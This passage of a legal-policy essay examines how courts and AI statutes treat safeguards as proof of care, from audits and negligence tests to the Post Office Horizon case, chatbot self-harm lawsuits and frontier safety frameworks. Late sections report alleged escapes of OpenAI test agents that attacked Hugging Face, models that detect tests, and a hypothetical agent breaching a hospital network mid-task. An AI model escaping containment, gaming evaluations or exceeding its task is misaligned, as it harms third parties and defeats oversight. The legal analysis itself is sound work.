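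The dossier would contain more information than almost any court in the table had. In the Idaho case, it would have had to include the formula's error rate, and in the Welsh case, a comparison of accuracy by sex and ethnicity. But its value depends heavily on the quality of the audit, and Caputo concedes that courts cannot verify whether the documents are accurate or the required procedures adequate. The right of rebuttal only partly solves this problem, because claimants would draw most of their evidence from a file that the agency compiled.

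Two earlier examples show how a weak audit could pass. A South Wales officer reviewed 290 face-match alerts by sex and ethnicity and saw no bias, but he lacked the figures needed to detect it. An auditor who checked only whether someone had compared groups would have passed his review. Smart Check would probably also have earned the presumption until its pilot.

An approval is informative only if auditors reject bad systems. Let *s* be the share of systems that are sound, *a* the share of sound systems that auditors approve, and *b* the share of defective systems that they approve. Then

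share of approved systems that are sound = (s × a) ÷ (s × a + (1 − s) × b).

If half of all systems are sound, and auditors approve 95% of the sound ones and 90% of the defective ones, then 51% of approved systems are sound, and a court learns almost nothing from the audit. If auditors approve only 20% of the defective ones, 83% of approved systems are sound, and a presumption in favor of approved systems begins to make sense.

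So somebody has to test the auditors. A standards body could give them systems with planted faults, such as Oregon's hidden 30% cut in care hours, and publish how many of the faults they find. The presumption could apply only after a system has run long enough to have results, and lapse after a major update until somebody measures the new version. Caputo thinks the auditing chain can be tested against outcomes, and says the proposal fails if audits cost as much as the complexity they are meant to control. But the article does not make the presumption depend on how well auditors perform.

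The auditors' independence is also a problem. Caputo proposes combining auditors inside each agency, government-wide auditors and a central office for the riskiest systems, possibly in the White House budget office. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Auditors in the executive branch may now find it harder to fail a system that the president likes. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, looks like the safer choice.

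### Evidentiary rights

Audits describe a system as a whole. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, wants individuals to have the power to test the software in their own cases. Stewart collected 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. Among the 120 that had ended, people succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases (93%) where they obtained at least some evidence about how the system had behaved, and in 1 of the 11 where they obtained none. A good explanation from the organisation made no visible difference, as all four people who received detailed explanations but no evidence lost.

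Those figures overstate the effect of evidence, as Stewart largely accepts. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and claimants with strong cases are more likely both to obtain documents and to win. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable allegations and none if their allegations stayed general, so the measure of access also partly reflects the strength of the case. One person did all the coding, and the number of failed cases differs slightly from one passage to another. Stewart also writes that the *Loomis* court called the secrecy of COMPAS "a significant problem", but the phrase comes from one justice's concurrence and refers to the court's own lack of understanding.

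The comparison between explanations and evidence is more useful, though it rests on few cases. The finding on online platforms is also more useful, because it shows that evidence helps claimants only where the law recognises their claim. Six claimants examined the platforms' algorithms in full but still lost, because an American statute, Section 230, shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

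Stewart proposes counterfactual interrogation, in which a person who has been refused would have 30 days to request access to a copy of the system as it was when it made the decision. They could then submit up to 50 altered applications to see whether the result changed. The organisation would not have to reveal its code. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42, below the required 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and scores 0.71. The higher score would not get her the job, but it would give her grounds for an appeal in which the employer would have to justify the difference.

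Loomis could have benefited from rerunning the tool with different answers. By entering 11 arrests instead of 12, or a different gender, he could have learned how the formula treated those inputs, which neither he nor his judge knew. These tests would not have shown whether the score predicted crime in Wisconsin, or revealed a fault that affects every input alike. They would also do little for a ration customer with worn fingerprints, who has no answer to change.

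A testing right could become an empty safeguard in at least two ways. First, an organisation could make the test copy behave better than the real system, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. To counter this, Stewart proposes unannounced checks by regulators, mandatory logs and penalties. Second, hardly anybody might use the right. The proposal spares people the cost of a lawyer, but someone who has just lost a benefit may not know which of fifty changes to try, so Stewart suggests that regulators supply ready-made sets of tests.

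The logs could help police cheating, and a regulator could also pool them to see how many people had tested a system, how often an irrelevant change reversed the result, and how many of those people then won their appeals. A defendant that cited the testing right in court would have to produce these figures. If 10,000 people had been refused and only 12 had used the test, the judge could give the safeguard little weight.

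## Safeguards as proof of care in lawsuits over AI harm

In most of the cases so far, someone asked a court to stop a practice or reopen a decision. A person who sues an AI company for damages seeks compensation for an injury that has already happened, and the company will often cite its safeguards as evidence that it took care. A sound written policy does not settle the lawsuit, because the court must consider what the company actually did.

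### Negligence and defective products

In a negligence claim, the claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, breached it and so caused harm. Safeguards matter at each stage:

- Duty: a company generally owes reasonable care to people it could foreseeably injure. It may take on more by promising protection. If it tells parents that it will alert them when a child seems to be in danger, it may have to make a careful effort to do so.
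- Breach: the court asks whether a reasonable company would have done more. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of the injury multiplied by its gravity.
- Causation: the claimant has to show that the harm would probably not have happened if the company had taken the missing precaution.

On Hand's approach, it is careless to leave out a safeguard if

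cost of the safeguard < expected harm without it − expected harm with it.

Suppose a chatbot causes $10 million of harm a year on average, and a monitoring system would cost $2 million. A reasonable company would install the system if it prevented 40% of the harm, saving $4 million, but could reasonably go without it if it prevented only 10%, saving $1 million. Judges and juries seldom do this calculation, but the test still depends on how much harm the safeguard prevents, and none of the courts in the cases above required anyone to prove that.

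Evidence that a safeguard has little effect can also help the company. Suppose that alerts to parents would prevent 30 of every 100 deaths of a certain kind. None of the 100 bereaved families could show from that figure that an alert would probably have saved their child, so the company could leave out a worthwhile safeguard without having to pay any of them.

A claimant can also argue that the product itself was defective. American law recognises three kinds of defect:

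- Manufacturing: the item departs from its maker's own design. The maker is liable however careful it was.
- Design: in many states the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.
- Warnings: the maker failed to give reasonable warnings or instructions.

An age check or a refusal to answer certain questions helps the defendant more than an ethics board or a safety framework (an AI developer's published document on how it will assess and limit severe risks), because it is part of the chatbot's design. A warning generally does not excuse a design that the maker could reasonably have made safer. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis*, by contrast, let judges keep using COMPAS with written cautions and no local study.

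Courts are still deciding whether a chatbot counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia pursue product liability claims over the design of Character.AI, a chatbot service her 14-year-old son had used before he killed himself. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

### Industry custom

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast from Virginia. Neither had a working radio that could pick up weather reports. They sailed into a gale off New Jersey, and two barges sank. By Judge Learned Hand's account, only one line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owners were no worse than most of their competitors. Hand held them liable anyway in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), writing that an industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

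Since then, American courts have treated custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. A common practice shows what is feasible and what experienced people think is worth paying for. But a whole industry can save money by protecting people too little.

Richard Epstein argued in *The Path to The T.J. Hooper* (1992) that courts should generally follow industry custom where the parties deal with each other, because the barge owners in that case could have asked for radios and paid for them. He did not extend this argument to accidents between strangers. On that view, custom would help an AI company more against a business customer than against the victim of a cyberattack. It would help little against a child, who could not be expected to compare the safeguards of rival chatbots.

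Medicine is the main exception, since courts usually let doctors' own customs set the standard of care. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Bryan Choi considered extending this approach to AI developers. He thought it could suit questions on which experts reasonably disagree, but only once AI is part of ordinary life. For now he favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took care.

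OpenAI already uses the custom argument. In a statement quoted in Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it said it had built protections for young people that "many other AI products lack". If that is true, it is some evidence of care, but it does not show whether the protections work, and a few companies can together set a low custom. Research on American employment cases suggests that judges can also come to accept a standard procedure without examining it.

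### Testing the Post Office's "countermeasures"

From 2000, the UK's Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system run by the technology company Fujitsu. Subpostmasters ran many of the branches under contract and had to make up any shortfall that Horizon showed. The Post Office blamed the shortfalls on carelessness or theft and prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters. More than 500 sued, arguing that the software had created the shortfalls.

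The Post Office replied that Horizon was "robust" and extremely unlikely to be the cause. Its expert, Robert Worden, relied partly on "countermeasures", such as automatic checks, change control and manual corrections. Both sides' experts agreed that Horizon contained many controls. The parties had agreed to ask the judge how far these controls reduced the risk of errors to an extremely low level. Fraser (2019) answered this question in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, after a trial that ran, with interruptions, from March to July 2019.

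The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, worked through thousands of Fujitsu's internal fault records. The evidence at trial included the following:

- Fujitsu staff had to intervene by hand in more than 10,000 transactions a week.
- In 2011 the auditors Ernst & Young found that the Post Office was not usually involved in testing software fixes. In 2013 a Post Office committee left one of the risks the auditors had raised unaddressed, because a remedy would cost over £1 million.
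- One fault had probably been in the system for five years before anyone discovered it.
- Fujitsu staff could insert transactions that looked like the subpostmaster's own. Until 2009 Fujitsu kept no logs of its most powerful users, and until July 2015 the logs recorded only when they logged on and off.

Worden considered the manual corrections essential. In many years the Post Office issued more than 100,000 of them, so this safeguard was certainly in use. But nobody could say how many corrected software faults, or how often subpostmasters who disputed a correction won. Fraser ruled that the corrections were not part of Horizon, and treated their large number as evidence that branch accounts were at material risk of being wrong.

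Worden also calculated how likely a fault was to affect a given claimant's branch in a given month. He started with about 3 million monthly branch accounts and raised the figure to 8 million because the claimants' branches were smaller than average. A fault that struck 16 times therefore had a 16 in 8 million chance, or 2 in a million. Horizon would have needed 50,000 such faults for the chance to reach even one in ten.

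The judge rejected this entirely. Faults did not occur at random, since one affected only foreign exchange and another only branches that served outlying sites. The claimants were not a random sample either, because they had reported unexplained shortfalls. Worden had also assumed a "good in-service record", which was itself in dispute.

The calculation gave the wrong probability. Suppose that software faults caused shortfalls in 3,000 of the 3 million monthly accounts, and that carelessness or theft caused them in another 6,000. The chance that a fault caused a shortfall in a given account is 1 in 1,000, but the chance that a given *shortfall* was caused by a fault is 3,000 ÷ 9,000, or 1 in 3. An AI company could make the same mistake by telling a jury that only one conversation in a million goes wrong. The jury needs to know how likely it is that the chatbot contributed to the injury in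 the case.

Fraser found that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". He called the claim that the controls had made the risk extremely low "a wholly complacent and unjustified position". He accepted that the 2017 version was much better, but did not let the Post Office use that version's reliability to defend the earlier ones. AI companies replace their models far more often, so a jury should also ask which version the evidence about a safeguard comes from.

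Judicial review would hardly have produced these findings. The fault records contained remarks Fujitsu staff had written for each other, including one from 2006 that a problem had "been around for years". Horizon's chief architect testified for the Post Office, but his answers under cross-examination damaged its case so badly that its own lawyers criticised his accuracy. Disclosure was still incomplete, and Fujitsu produced 5,000 more error logs after the trial ended.

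Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), who represented the subpostmasters, concluded in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that a party needs a realistic case backed by careful evidence. Money also mattered. In 2007 the High Court ordered Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster who represented himself and had no expert, to repay about £26,000 and pay £321,000 in costs.

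### Chatbots and self-harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards. His parents alleged that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that nothing stopped the conversations.

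If both figures are right, the safeguards activated hundreds of times and he still died. That does not prove that they never help anyone, and people who seek help after a safeguard message rarely appear in lawsuits. But OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The company could measure this decline by running test conversations of different lengths, and a court could ask for the results.

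After families sued AI companies, state governments did too. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI's maker was the first by a state against an AI chatbot company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for gross negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices, as Top Class Actions (2026) reported.

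Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) quotes OpenAI citing age prediction, tools for parents and a ban on advertising aimed at children as protections. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) calls the parental controls nominal. Teenagers do not have to link their accounts to a parent's, and parents who do link accounts receive alerts only in "limited situations".

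The effect of such controls is a product of several shares:

harm prevented = (share of teenagers with linked accounts) × (share of dangerous conversations that trigger an alert) × (share of alerts that lead a parent to help).

If those shares were 10%, 50% and 50%, the controls would prevent harm in 2.5% of dangerous conversations. OpenAI should be able to calculate at least the first share from its own records.

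Florida relies on outside tests instead. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers and typically received a short warning followed by detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. Another study found that chatbots often endorsed bad ideas from supposed teenagers, but its figures cover several products. Both studies date from August 2025, before OpenAI introduced parental controls that September, so they are poor evidence about ChatGPT today. Those controls also can't show that OpenAI was careful in April.

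Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reviews the complaints, which mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The states say its age ratings and an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research were among the measures that gave a false impression of safety. They also allege that some guardrails are easy to get around.

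A deception claim treats the safeguard as a statement to customers. The states don't have to prove that a missing alert caused a particular death, only that OpenAI misled people about its protections. Evidence that a safeguard does little helps the states, though it could defeat a parent's negligence claim for lack of causation. No court had ruled on these allegations by early December 2026.

### Insurers and employers

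Insurers defend automated tools by pointing to their doctors. UnitedHealth uses a program called nH Predict in decisions about nursing care for older patients. Patients allege that the program replaced the doctors' judgment, while UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. The remaining claims are for breach of contract, because the insurer's documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would decide.

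In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026), a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents on:

- how nH Predict works, and whether its designers meant it to supplant doctors;
- the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board, and who sits on it;
- how managers evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend care;
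- the savings that UnitedHealth expected.

These would show whether human review was meaningful. Review by a doctor whose bonus depended on agreeing with the software would be a weak safeguard, however carefully the contract described it. But the judge refused access to the source code, the underlying data, and documents on compliance with accepted medical standards. The claimants may therefore learn who made the decisions but not how often they were medically wrong.

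The evidence on effect is limited. A Senate inquiry found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using the tool in 2019, though this does not prove that the extra denials were wrong. The patients' 2023 complaint alleged that over 90% of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. On those figures, appeals overturned fewer than two denials in every 1,000. By mid-2026 the parties were still preparing for a ruling on whether the case could proceed as a class action.

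Another insurer, Cigna, relied on doctors' signatures. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is strong evidence that most of the doctors did not read the patients' files.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicant Derek Mobley alleges that screening software from Workday, a human resources company, discriminates by age, race and disability. Workday says employers make the hiring decisions, but Mobley said one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. A federal court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

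The most informative evidence of care may stay secret. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to disclose the bias tests it had run on its software. Attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results. American courts generally don't let a party rely on privileged material while withholding it, so Workday may have to disclose the tests if it wants to cite them as proof of care. The ruling still encourages companies to test through lawyers and reveal only good results. The police force in *Bridges* breached its duty by failing to test for bias, but a company in Workday's position can test and keep the results private.

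### Time limits and parental tools on social media

The social media trials produced the most direct evidence of whether safeguards work. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Meta cited protections such as teen accounts and parental tools. Her lawyers confronted it with Project MYST, an internal study in which parental supervision had little association with whether teenagers could control their use.

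TikTok settled before that trial, but some of its figures had already leaked through faulty redactions in an earlier Kentucky lawsuit. NPR reported in 2024 that TikTok had tested a prompt asking teenagers to stop after 60 minutes. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. According to the same documents, TikTok judged the tool by whether media coverage of it improved public trust.

A fall of a minute and a half is about 1.4%, so the prompt did almost nothing for the average user, though it may have helped a few. The Los Angeles jury gave no detailed reasons, and its verdict does not establish that Meta's tools were useless. The disclosures suggest asking an AI company for the results of its own experiments on a safeguard. States have since won $942 million from Meta on consumer protection claims, and the suits against OpenAI take the same approach.

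### Severe harm from advanced models

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the state Attorney General's Office, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental AI agents escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI had described its test environments as secure and closely monitored, but California alleges that OpenAI missed earlier signs of escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

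In August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote that OpenAI never confirmed that the environment was isolated, and that the agents ran without the filters OpenAI uses to block dangerous hacking in its public products. The safeguards in ChatGPT are therefore poor evidence of care in this case. California also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. That number shows that containment could fail, but calculating a failure rate would require the number of test runs. OpenAI may have an answer to these allegations.

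A safeguard against a much rarer disaster may never have faced a real one. If a developer runs *N* independent tests and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about

3 ÷ N.

After 1,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The calculation is also valid only if the tests resemble real use. They often don't, because users try things the testers never thought of, and some models can detect a test and behave differently.

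Causation will be hardest to prove when a person misuses a model. Suppose someone who wants to build a weapon has a 10% chance of succeeding alone and a 15% chance with a chatbot's help. If the attempt succeeds, the chance that the help made the difference is (15 − 10) ÷ 15, or one in three. A court that requires proof that the help "more likely than not" made the difference would reject the claim, even though the chatbot raised the chance of success by half. The developer may also argue that the attacker's crime was the real cause, and courts usually then ask whether the crime was foreseeable. A safety framework that discusses that kind of attack would be evidence against the developer on that question.

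An escape like the one in July is easier to trace, provided the developer kept records and hands them over. California accuses OpenAI of responding to its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence. American judges also let juries infer negligence from an accident if the defendant controlled the cause and such accidents do not normally happen without negligence. A claimant could argue that this rule covers agents breaking out of a company's own laboratory.

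Several of the earlier patterns of deference could carry over to these lawsuits. Jurors may treat a detailed safety framework as proof of care, as judges did with employers' grievance procedures. Like the *Loomis* justices with COMPAS, they may also feel unable to choose between experts who disagree about an advanced model. The claimant usually bears the burden of proof, so missing evidence will normally help the company.

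Other patterns should not carry over to lawsuits over AI harm. The Indian majority hesitated to strike down an Act of Parliament, but a private developer is not elected and has no margin of appreciation. A claim for damages also can't succeed or fail on the wording of a policy, as the challenge to the Met's facial recognition policy did. Requests to prevent future harm are different because a judge has to predict what will happen. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of the states want to restrict self-improving models unless someone can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values. That would put the burden of proof on the developer.

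Tort scholars disagree about whether negligence law can deal adequately with AI harm. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (RAND, 2024), by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, treats existing tort law as a significant legal risk for careless developers. It warns that a company that falls short of the industry's leading safety practices may greatly increase its exposure to liability. This encourages companies to match the most careful developer, but not to do more when the whole industry's safeguards are inadequate.

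Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil thinks negligence cases focus on narrow precautions and overlook whether a company should have built a system at all. Under strict liability, courts would also not have to judge the safeguards, since a developer that relied on a useless one would pay for the resulting harm. The objection is that careful developers would pay too, which could discourage useful products along with dangerous ones.

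Damages don't work after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or leaves nobody to sue. Weil therefore proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of a much larger one. If an accident suggested a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, the punitive damages would be $10 million. If the chance were one in 10,000, they would be $1 billion. The jury would have to choose between these figures with no track record to go on, and the defendant would own most of the relevant tests.

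## Laws that give legal weight to written safeguards

In a damages trial, the jury decides how strongly a safety framework shows that an AI developer took care. Legislatures can decide this in advance. California and New York require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Texas lets a recognised risk programme support a defence. EU law presumes that a company complies if it meets technical standards, and presumes that a product is defective if its maker withholds evidence.

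In a hypothetical case, a developer's published framework requires it to test each new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and to add safeguards if the score passes a threshold. One model scores below the threshold, so the developer releases it without the added safeguards. Months later, a customer gives an agent running on the model a routine maintenance task. To finish the job, the agent breaks into a hospital group's network and shuts down equipment, and 120 patients die. The developer did everything its framework required, but the test missed what the model could do.

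### Publishing a framework and following it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, for instance through an unsupervised cyberattack.

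The framework has to describe how the developer sets thresholds, reviews whether its mitigations are adequate and uses outsiders to assess whether they work. But the law does not set the thresholds or require any particular result. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." Once a company has chosen its rules, it must follow them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

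SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to follow their written safeguards, because they can be penalized for breaking them. The Wisconsin court attached no such penalty to its written warnings. SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise little, because a vague framework is easier to follow than a precise one.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk. Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to the Californian model and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act, so it might set standards for what a framework contains.

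Illinois is the first state to require independent annual audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor Pritzker signed the statute in July, and the audits start in 2028. The Act has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and published reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Because the auditors check whether a developer complied, they should catch one that ignores its framework, but they may find little fault with one that faithfully follows a poor framework.

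In the hospital case, the developer would have to report the deaths but would probably owe no penalty in any of the three states. The patients' families could still sue for negligence. Legislators wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that safety would depend partly on "frontier developers taking due care", so they evidently did not expect transparency to replace care.

### Risk programmes as a defence

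The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, mainly prohibits people from developing or deploying AI with intent to cause certain harms, such as self-harm, crime or unlawful discrimination. Only the state attorney general can enforce it. The Act presumes that a company used reasonable care unless the state proves otherwise, so a defendant benefits from this presumption before it has shown any safeguard.

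A company also escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through testing, or through an internal review if it "substantially complies" with a recognised framework such as the generative AI profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The defence usefully rewards companies for carrying out reviews, because the review must have found the violation. But it doesn't depend on how many other violations the review missed.

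Colorado's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act would have required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Companies that met the Act's requirements, including having a risk management programme, would have been presumed to have used reasonable care. Governor Polis signed a repeal on 14 May 2026, weeks before the Act was due to take effect, so no court applied the presumption.

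Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. The law is due to start on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* reports that it requires transparency, records and human review, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A lender could therefore comply by notifying applicants, keeping records and having an employee review refusals, even if the employee overturned as many correct refusals as wrong ones. The lender would still have to obey ordinary discrimination law.

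Safe harbour proposals go furthest. A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) summarises a bill under which a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it met two conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It had published a safety protocol and a transparency report on its website.

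Critical harms included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by EU safety requirements, or through an agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI supported the bill, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. The bill was still in a Senate committee that spring, and Illinois enacted a different bill in July. In Congress, the RISE Act of 2025 would have protected developers of tools used by professionals such as doctors, if the developers published documents describing the model and its instructions.

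The Illinois proposal required much less than SB 53, since its summary mentions publishing a protocol but not following it. A company that broke its own protocol might still lose the protection if a jury found the breach reckless, but not if it was merely careless.

The Texas and Colorado laws would hardly apply to the hospital case, because the developer intended no harm and its model made no decision about a consumer. Under the Illinois bill, the families would have to prove recklessness, meaning roughly that the developer knew of a serious risk and disregarded it. The developer's best evidence that it did not know would be the low test score, so a test that missed the danger would protect it better than one that found it.

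### Meeting technical standards

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, among other things, but mostly in general terms. Accuracy, for instance, has to be "appropriate". The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing detailed standards for meeting these requirements. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets it "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the requirements that the standard covers. A regulator can still rebut the presumption.

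This rewards adequacy. Experts judge in advance that a set of measures is good enough, and the company then shows that it took them. How much the presumption is worth depends on what a standard measures. Two standards for a face-matching system might read:

- The provider shall set an acceptable false match rate for each group of people and document its reasons.
- The false match rate shall not exceed 1 in 10,000 for any group, in a test on at least 100,000 people from each.

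A company with a poor system could meet the first requirement by writing a careful memo. The second would have exposed the differences between ethnic groups that the National Physical Laboratory found in a British police tool, but only if the test resembled actual use. Companies also help write the standards, so a standard can turn industry custom into a legal presumption. American judges have refused to give custom that much weight since *The T.J. Hooper*.

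The standards were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems. For most of these systems, the start date would move from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Until a standard exists, they "may rely on codes of practice" to show that they comply. Under the first code, published in July 2025, signatories are asked to write and carry out a safety framework. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit both the European code and SB 53.

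After the hospital deaths, a developer that had signed the code would be in a fairly strong position to contest a fine. The Commission could still examine whether the developer's tests were good enough to satisfy the code, which the Californian attorney general could not easily do under SB 53. Whatever it decided, the families would not be compensated, because the AI Act does not govern damages.

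### Withholding evidence

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) does. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and that the defect caused the damage. The directive makes this easier for claims about complicated products:

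1. The claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The judge limits disclosure to what is necessary and protects trade secrets.
3. If the maker doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.
4. If the maker does comply but the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The court must then presume it.
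5. The maker can try to rebut either presumption.

The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. This makes it easier to claim compensation when a developer breaks a safety rule in the AI Act, but complying with the Act doesn't prove that the product was safe.

A rule like this could have helped Loomis, who had to prove the influence of gender without seeing the formula. But the directive has the same gap as the English duty of candour, because a developer that never measured how often its safeguard fails has no failure rate to disclose. The presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove may help there, but the claimant must first show that a defect was likely.

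In the hospital case, the families could sue if the hospitals were in the EU and the model reached the market after the start date. Following the framework would not be a defence, and the developer would have to hand over its test records or face the presumption. Its best defence might be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at that time, not what one company's tests found, so this defence would fail if another laboratory had already published a test that detected the problem. The hospital group could not use the directive to recover its own losses, because only individuals can claim.

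| Law | Highest level of proof it rewards | The hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois frameworks | Operation | No penalty, and families may sue for negligence |
| Texas AI law | Operation | No violation, and families may sue for negligence |
| Illinois safe harbour bill SB 3444 | Existence | Families lose unless the developer was reckless |
| EU standards and codes | Adequacy, and operation where the standard requires it | Developer may avoid a fine, with no effect on damages |
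| EU Product Liability Directive | Safety of the product itself | Families can win without proving carelessness |

### Do safety frameworks reduce risk?

Most evidence on safety frameworks concerns their text. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Most frameworks did not quantify the risk the company would accept or specify when it would pause development. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks, graded seven companies on safety more broadly. The best overall grade was a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to control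 AI as capable as humans.

Groups that want stricter safety rules did both gradings, and companies have since revised their frameworks. The gradings are evidence that the frameworks were inadequate by demanding standards, but they cannot show that a company that scored 35% caused less harm than one that scored 8%.

On operation, the record is mixed. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold in its framework. So a framework can change what a company does. But critics have repeatedly accused companies of not keeping to their commitments:

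- In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking a commitment it had made at a 2024 summit.
- In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that the rating required safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, as Fortune (2026) reported. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".
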